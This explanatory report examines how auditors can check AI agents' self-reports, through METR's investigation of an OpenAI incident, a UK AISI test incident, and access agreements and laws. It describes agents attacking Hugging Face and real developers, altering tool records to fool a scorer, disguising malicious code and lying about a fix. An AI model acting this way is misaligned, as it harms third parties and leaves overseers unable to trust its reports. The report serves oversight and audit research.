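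The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their reasoning also relied on the belief that the scoring program would search their transcripts for cheating. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's version had no such check. The transcripts show this belief, but to find out that it was false, the investigators had to learn how OpenAI had set up the test.

These terms fell short of METR's own proposal for investigating serious incidents, which, according to The Decoder, included trying to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that investigators could publish basic facts sooner with a narrower one. The agreement with OpenAI was for a narrower investigation, which did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how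 training had produced the behaviour.

### What changed between the three visits

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. Each time they received more data or had more time to study it, so their successive drafts show how much their conclusions depended on access.

| Visit | Data | State of the investigators' knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries at first; later about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board | No confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or what was missing |
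| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all, and the full board | A better picture of how agents reasoned about ethical limits and what they posted, but evidence that most of the activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had | Nearly complete transcripts, an order of events for the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that agents had altered some records |

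OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. During the early August visit, the investigators tested how much this selection covered. They took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. Only three were in the selected transcripts. With so few messages, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 4% to 48%.

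OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to roughly 20–30%. The true share is probably slightly higher, because the search missed some matches. The transcripts that OpenAI had chosen for their relevance to the attack therefore did not include the sources of about 70% of the messages about it.

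The broader search selected the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the text identifying the message board. It is much easier for a reader to work out what this simple rule would miss than what a long list of suspicious signs would miss. The investigators had proposed a wider set of data on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to use the existing set because assembling more would take substantial extra time. OpenAI provided the fuller set after the tests showed how much was missing.

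The fuller transcripts changed several conclusions. The investigators had seen the word "PHASEONE" in many messages and taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They now learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to one agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent, and could now confirm that it usually did. After the early August visit they still did not know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was, but by the end of the investigation they could follow individual projects from one agent to the next.

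The discovery of altered records matters most for auditors. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and if the investigation had ended on 6 August, the investigators would have treated the tool outputs in the transcripts as genuine in their report. They did not have time to repeat every analysis, so some parts of the final report still rest on the smaller set.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

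In mid-August the investigators repeated their tracing test on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from those written between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files. For each one, they instructed an AI system to search every transcript for the action that had written it. The results were:

- 93 messages for which it found both the agent and the action
- 6 messages for which it found the likely agent but not the action, for example because the transcript ended too early
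- 1 message for which it found no agent

The report's more detailed breakdown lists seven messages in the middle group, which would make 101 in all, so one of its counts must be off by one.

The test gives two estimates. The agents in the set wrote about 99% of the messages, and the transcripts contain the writing of about 93%. To see how uncertain the first figure is, let p be the true share of messages whose authors are in the set. The lower limit of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which a sample of 100 would contain 99 or more such messages only 2.5% of the time:

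p¹⁰⁰ + 100 × p⁹⁹ × (1 − p) = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.945

The interval therefore runs from about 94.5% to almost 100%. The same method gives about 86% to 97% for the second figure. Wijk and colleagues put the two shares at "well over 95%" and "a bit over 90%". Both are reasonable best estimates, but with a sample of 100, the true shares could be somewhat lower. A sample of 400 messages with the same proportions would have narrowed the second range to about 90–95%.

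The test was suited to finding missing transcripts because it started from the messages on the board, much as an auditor looking for unlogged emails should start from the mail gateway's deliveries. But it measured the share of messages, not agents, so an agent that joined the attack and posted only once or twice would almost certainly not have appeared in the sample. The AI system could also have matched a message to the wrong agent, which would make the transcripts look more complete than they were.

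The test also could not detect agents that communicated outside the board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same internal system. The investigators thought this estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully. They also found agents exchanging files through outside services, though their searches of the transcripts suggested this was a small part of the total.

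Agents might have changed the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw an attempt succeed. They consider a significant change unlikely but cannot rule it out, because they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

The missing times were easier to estimate. Agents often saw the current time in the output of a tool, so the investigators used those times as fixed points and estimated the ones in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of the fixed points, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test overrepresents stretches of a transcript with many fixed points, and errors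 near the start or end could be larger. The method can show which day an agent joined the attack, but not always which of two agents made a discovery first.

### Altered tool records

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the agents had altered. All the alterations the investigators found were small and easy to recognize as tests. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scoring program, not people. The investigators looked for subtler or more extensive changes and found none, but they note that a successful alteration might leave no trace in the transcript. They argue that agents capable of hiding large changes would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind. This inference is sensible, but it relies on the same transcripts.

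The true share is probably higher than 7%, because the search identified 96 transcripts but missed several that the investigators already knew about, including the one from the agent that started the board.

Tool output is usually more reliable evidence than the model's own text, unless the agent can interfere with it before the software stores it. An auditor so needs an independent record as well as the transcript, such as a network log on a machine the agent cannot reach or the records of the organization the agent contacted.

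One agent reasoned that it should not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because that would pose serious ethical risks. As far as the investigators know, it did neither. Its transcript can support the claim that it intended to hold back, but Hugging Face's logs would be better evidence that it did. The investigators did not compare the two sets of records systematically, and they relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details. Hugging Face's report that it cut off the agents on 13 July does match the transcripts, which show agents losing access at that time.

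The agents' chain of thought revealed more than some of the tool records did. Agents wrote openly about wanting to change their transcripts, and a search for attempts to disguise their reasoning found none. The agents seemed to assume that the scoring program would not read their reasoning. An auditor can't count on the same openness from agents that expect someone to read it.

### Reading the records with AI

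Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at an average of one million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 working years to read at a normal speed. The investigators had six days on site. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and then checked selected passages by hand. These agents often directed other agents.

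These agents ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. The search for agents that tried to warn a person returned ten cases. Only three to six were real, and in all of them the agent considered warning someone but did not. The search for altered records missed known cases. The investigators had little or no time to study the results of some other searches.

Other errors were harder to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the main findings. The investigators think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

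GPT-5.6 Sol had another weakness as a reader of the transcripts, because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too serious. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

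Anyone with access to the board can recount its messages. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less certain, because it depends on an AI reader recognizing deception and reporting it. The investigators warn that the examples they received may make the agents' reasoning look more innocent and their cooperation more impressive than they really were.

An auditor in the same position could give part of the data to a model from another developer and compare the results. Zhao's idea of planting known violations would also help. If the auditor hid 50 altered records in a copy of the transcripts and the AI reader found 30, the auditor would know that the reader misses many alterations of that kind.

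### Redactions and independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. As a safeguard, the investigators negotiated a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text does not mention. The statement says that OpenAI had not.

The redactions still limit what readers can check. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the parts they were unsure about. They initially estimated that system resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board, then lowered the figure to 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change, so readers cannot check whether it was justified.

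The investigators also had to trust OpenAI on some points. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign to the contrary. It also told them that they were missing no critical steps from the period between 26 June and 6 July. The one transcript they saw from that period shows an agent coming across a message board that others were already using. OpenAI had erased that board's messages on 6 July when it replaced the system that stored them.

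Critics called the terms far too narrow. They objected that the dates covered excluded both the start of the behaviour and the later break-in at OpenAI, and that the investigators could not use the main model and had to rely on one that had taken part in the attack. Some rejected the word "independent" because OpenAI could edit the report, supplied the free model use, and would decide whether to invite the investigators back. One critic wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that aviation accident investigators have.

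Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that the investigators did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also describe OpenAI as forthcoming and consider the investigation a strong precedent.

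The published report partly supports both sides. It contains findings that embarrass OpenAI and lists its own gaps in unusual detail, and OpenAI provided the data that overturned earlier conclusions. But the investigators could not pursue the questions that mattered most to the critics, such as how the behaviour arose. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so readers have no independent confirmation of what that report says about OpenAI's safeguards and response.

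### An incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident on machines it ran itself. AISI reports that on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of agents' hacking skills, and that it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what was happening. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes 122 attempts at two challenges. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations.

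Network monitoring, rather than anything the agents said, revealed their actions. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real software project. When another user pointed this out, the agent denied any wrongdoing. It then replaced the code with a new malicious version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. Someone who saw only its replies might have believed it, but comparing the two versions would have shown that the claim was false.

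Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, AISI did not have to ask another organization for records. It had its own network alerts as well as the agents' reasoning. It also reported on a fixed set of 122 attempts, so its figures give a rate. Agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of the attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. The rate applies only to these challenges and this mix of seven models, which AISI tested with some of the developers' safety filters switched off.

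AISI was investigating its own failure, so its report has the same weakness as any internal check. But it published parts of the agents' reasoning, which let outsiders judge some of its interpretation. In one passage, an agent concluded that the website it was using was probably real, but still treated the developers it had found there as part of the exercise. By the time of its report, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts.

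In October, AISI (2026) followed up with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted this way. Anthropic, the model's developer, analysed its behaviour separately. Having both analyses helps check claims about why the model acted as it did, because two organizations with different interests can examine the same conduct.

### Anthropic's revised account and METR's investigation there

Anthropic had meanwhile changed its explanation of the incidents it disclosed in July. It had first attributed them largely to the models being mistaken about where they were, based on their chains of thought. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that in September Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The new explanation includes recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause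 harm.

Anthropic based the revision on three further kinds of evidence. It generated new continuations from points in the original transcripts, tested the models outside the original context, and analysed their activations. All three methods require access to the model. The investigators at OpenAI had no access to the main model, so their account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face still depends mainly on what the agents wrote.

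Anthropic's first search had also been incomplete. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that the review of 141,006 test sessions had missed a set of sessions containing a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, although it had the transcripts, the staff and the model. An outside auditor given only the first set of sessions would have missed it too, even after checking every one.

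On 9 September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the incidents. The terms, as the Straits Times reports them, are broader than those at OpenAI. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It therefore does not show whether the broader terms produced better answers about the agents' conduct.

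The November report shows what longer access can add. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR received internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. This access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and it concluded that the public version understated how fast development was accelerating.

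But Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's statement that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster.

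## What access agreements and laws provide

Anthropic could redact METR's findings because their agreement allowed it. In most audits of AI developers, a contract specifies what the auditor may read, whom they may question and what they may publish. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually negotiate these contracts case by case and that the public rarely sees the terms. Some laws also require record-keeping, and a few let public authorities demand the records.

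### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company's safety and security. Their feasibility estimates date from January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited (usually a few weeks) | API access to several versions of a model, with chain of thought and word probabilities; the ability to switch off some safety filters; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
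| 2. Moderate (months) | Gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets and standardizing methods |
| 3. High (several years) | White-box access to all models; detailed logs with cryptographic protection; internal messages; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
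| 4. Very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs across the company's machines; hardware checks; several independently chosen audit teams; inspections at short notice | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

An auditor at level 1 could find that an agent misreports its work on test tasks, but would have to rely on the company's account of an earlier run. At level 2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and use a statistical test, similar to the random-choice questions, to check whether the audited model is the one customers use. A company that hid something for a long time could still go undetected.

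Level 3 would expose most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes were very high, because the company might have compromised the monitoring. Only level 4 is meant to rule out significant deception by the company. They compare it to verifying arms control treaties and expect it to need government involvement.

The levels measure confidence in a whole company, so they fit self-reports imperfectly. An auditor checking whether an agent ran a test suite last Tuesday needs a transcript and the machine's own records, not several years of access. Some other claims depend on records that no developer holds. Brundage and colleagues list dozens of sources for companies to open, but a customer's mail gateway is not among them, so an auditor with everything on the list might still be unable to confirm that an agent sent a customer's email.

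Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without a good reason, as they would under established standards for financial audits. That is a reasonable way to judge a company, but it can't show that an agent's report is false. If the operator refuses to hand over the only log of a deletion, auditors still can't determine whether the agent deleted the file.

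### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, the company's internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose.

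The companies had no right to approve that public report, although they saw a draft a week before publication. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. METR says the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than previous outside evaluations had.

Other terms favoured the companies. A company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then withdrew. If companies with bad results were more likely to leave, the published report would make the industry look safer than it was, even if every sentence in it were true.

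Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it calls subjective. Companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims but did not meet this threshold.

METR acknowledges, as the investigators at OpenAI later did, that the need for good working relationships with companies affected its decisions. METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and the same need made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

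Access to raw chains of thought is the most useful part of these terms for checking self-reports, because a developer's public product may show only a summary of them or nothing at all. But METR obtained them by running the models itself. To check what an agent had told an employee, an auditor would need to choose stored runs from inside the company and read their transcripts, and METR's summary of the terms doesn't mention a right to do that.

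### Grading an auditor's independence

Whether METR was "independent" in the pilot depends on what the word means. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, replace the yes-or-no question with three grades, each from 0 to 3. The principal grade depends on who controls the auditor, the substrate grade on shared components such as the model, tools, safety filters and hosting, and the evidence grade on who could have altered the records without detection.

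| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization | A different model version, with some shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company engages and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records whose fingerprints an outside party holds |
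| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared trained component, and a separate path to the data | Records from attested hardware or verifiable inference |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three because, Ghanem and Al-Bander reason, a company seeking an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weakness. A regulator's auditor would therefore receive a 0 for using the audited agent's own model to read that agent's account of itself.

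The substrate grade matters because similar models tend to miss the same faults. Suppose an agent and an AI auditor each miss a share p of all faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Then

probability that both miss a fault = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults are missed by both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%, so the auditor fails to catch more than half of the faults the agent misses. With a correlation of 1, the auditor catches none of them.

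Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than it seems to. A group of n equally correlated auditors provides the equivalent of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, that number never reaches two, however many auditors join. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges rated generated text rather than auditing agents, so the figure is only a rough guide.

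Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an example in which an internal audit team checks an agent that matches invoices to orders, using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, and that the team reports 60% of the faults it finds. The second agent then catches about 9.9% of the faults that the first missed, and the team reports 60% of those, or 5.9%. This arrangement detects no faults of two of the four kinds, one of which is an operator rewriting the log.

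An outside firm with a different vendor's model, a fixed matching program and attested records would report 83.7% on average. These figures rest on unmeasured assumptions, so they illustrate the argument but do not test it. Ghanem and Al-Bander also concede that taking the lowest grade assumes a 2 means much the same on each scale. Redrawing the boundaries on one scale could change an audit's grade even if the audit itself stayed the same.

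METR's pilot scores at most 2 for its principal because, although METR is a separate organization, no outside body appointed it or gave it enforceable access, and companies could leave silently. The evidence grade is lower because the companies controlled their own logs, which would earn a 1, and a written description of how a company monitors its agents is closer to a 0. Since the lowest grade counts, the pilot can't score above 1, whatever AI tools METR used to analyse the material.

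An audit can get a low grade and still have correct findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 24-minute review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by a Claude model. The review would score 0 for its substrate because Anthropic's own model was reviewing Anthropic. Yet it criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had redacted in full an incident among the most informative about the models' behaviour. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Readers learn much less when such a reviewer reports no faults than when it reports one.

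A high evidence grade can mislead too, because it covers integrity but not completeness. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. They therefore want every important record to state whether the reading finished, what it covered and what it left out.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

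In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. In the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

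Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had begun to receive this access. NDTV reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

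Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for external evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing a chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. METR is in the highest tier, which provides employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

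Even METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Of these, the exclusion of customer data matters most for checking self-reports. METR may be able to check what an agent told an Anthropic researcher, but if an agent told a paying customer that it had backed up a database, METR would not see the transcript, because it is customer data.

Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, raises a different concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Ghanem and Al-Bander's principal scale doesn't capture this objection,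 because Accenture would score a 2 with or without the joint business.

Three reviews that METR published in the autumn show how much access terms can vary within one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

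In November METR published two reviews that drew on much more internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought the models might already have crossed.

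The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the heavily redacted report on the pace of AI research. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. This review was based on deeper access than the one Anthropic could have vetoed, from which it removed nothing. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, because an auditor with little access has little confidential information to reveal.

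Neither November review came from the new programme. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the work on the pace of AI research began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them. METR had tentatively planned to repeat its four-company pilot in late 2026, but its list of publications up to 5 November includes no second industry-wide report.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

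OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes further limits.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can question, and may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
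| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents, for six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
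| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Internal models and systems, with Goodfire's interpretability tools | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR's agreement comes closest to what an auditor of self-reports needs. METR can use the transcripts to compare what a model claimed during training with what the tools returned, and it can run new experiments on the checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could make that kind of comparison for the main model but could not run new experiments on it. Goodfire is set to examine activations, but it is also helping OpenAI debug training, so its work resembles technical support as much as an audit.

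Apollo accepted an unusual rule that it may publish something an OpenAI employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule stops an auditor from publishing office rumours as findings. It also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if no document records it, although readers would learn that something was missing.

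thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat system, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, maintains that the access will help evaluators "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", and calls this only a first phase.

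Auditors also need employees who feel free to answer questions. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whichever side is right, staff who fear for their jobs are likely to tell an auditor less, and an interview transcript won't show what they left out.

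### Duties to keep records and powers to see them

These agreements are all voluntary, so a company can offer less access next time. Laws are more durable, but a law that requires a company to keep a log might not give an outside auditor the right to read it.

The EU AI Act requires suppliers and business users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs required by Article 12 for at least six months, if they control those logs. National authorities can request the logs, but the Act gives no such power to an auditor hired by a customer. The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Ordinary coding agents usually fall into neither group.

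The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require a model's developer to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which is broad enough to include the weights and activations. It can fine a developer that refuses.

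These are the strongest access powers discussed here, and an expert whom the Commission appointed could receive a 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's principal scale. But they exist to check whether a developer complies with the Act. A customer who doubts an agent's report about one deleted file can't invoke them. They also apply to the developer, so they don't directly cover a mail gateway that another company runs.

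Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to involve independent evaluators in many cases, and to let some of them study the most capable version of a model, including its chain of thought. They also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a random sample of inputs and outputs from their tests. These few test transcripts could reveal that a model tends to misreport, but they wouldn't include the run a customer was asking about.

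California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An incident report is the company's own account, and neither law gives private auditors a general right to examine the evidence behind it. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help customers choose an auditor, but it wouldn't give that auditor access to any records.

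The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI have presented their new programmes partly as a response to it. Under the pledge, companies still choose their auditors and negotiate what the auditors can see.

| Instrument | Transcripts | Model internals | Operators' logs | Who may look |
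|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 and related duties | Only if the log includes them | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes, if the developer holds them and they bear on compliance | Yes, on request | Only those the developer holds | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| EU code of practice | Samples from tests | Not guaranteed | No | The AI Office; evaluators the developer works with |
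| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No general access | No | No | State authorities and the public, through the company's reports |
| California's proposed auditor register | No | No | No | Nobody gains access |
| White House accord | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Auditors the company selects |

A lawsuit can give access to more evidence than most of these rules. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In a US civil case, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other and seek them from third parties. These documents could include transcripts and another company's network logs. But courts can keep such evidence confidential, and a lawsuit usually begins long after the run in question, when some logs may no longer exist.

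### What the remedies for companies' objections hide

Companies have reasonable objections to opening their records, most commonly that they need to protect trade secrets. Each of the usual remedies makes something harder for the auditor to see. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a small "clean team" reads confidential papers in a closed room and keeps them from colleagues who could misuse them. Casper and colleagues propose on-site work and confidentiality agreements. A company could also divide the evidence among several teams of auditors.

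Auditors who work on-site can see the original records, but they may be unable to take copies away, use their own software or return when a new question arises. For checking self-reports, dividing the evidence between teams can be worse than these restrictions. At least one person needs to see both the transcripts and the network logs, because otherwise nobody may notice that a transcript shows three uploads and the network log shows four.

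Brundage and colleagues also mention AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share. These summaries protect secrets well, but they give the auditor another AI-written report to verify. If the summarizer is from the same model family as the audited agent, it may miss the same things. If the company allows it, an auditor could test the summarizer by planting known facts in the material and checking whether they appear in the summary.

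Redaction protects secrets at a later stage, by hiding evidence from readers but not from the auditor. If the auditor has the right to say which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, as METR did in November, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

Security is a stronger objection than secrecy alone, because stolen model weights can't be recovered and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues point to at least two developers that have also had research secrets stolen.

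Companies can reduce the risk of a leak by giving auditors monitored company computers, but the monitoring could also show the company which files the auditors open and what they suspect. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments in which the company can't observe or influence the auditors' tests. Trusted hardware may eventually make this possible. So far Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, and only on small models outside commercial use.

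Users' privacy is the hardest objection to meet without losing the evidence. Excluding customer data, as Anthropic does, also excludes nearly all the reports that agents make to customers. Replacing names and addresses with codes preserves the order of events, but an auditor can't tell whether an email went to the client or to a stranger with a similar name. When a customer disputes a report, the simplest solution is for them to agree to release the transcript and their own logs. This works for one dispute but doesn't give auditors a representative sample of reports, because customers who believe a false report have no reason to come forward.

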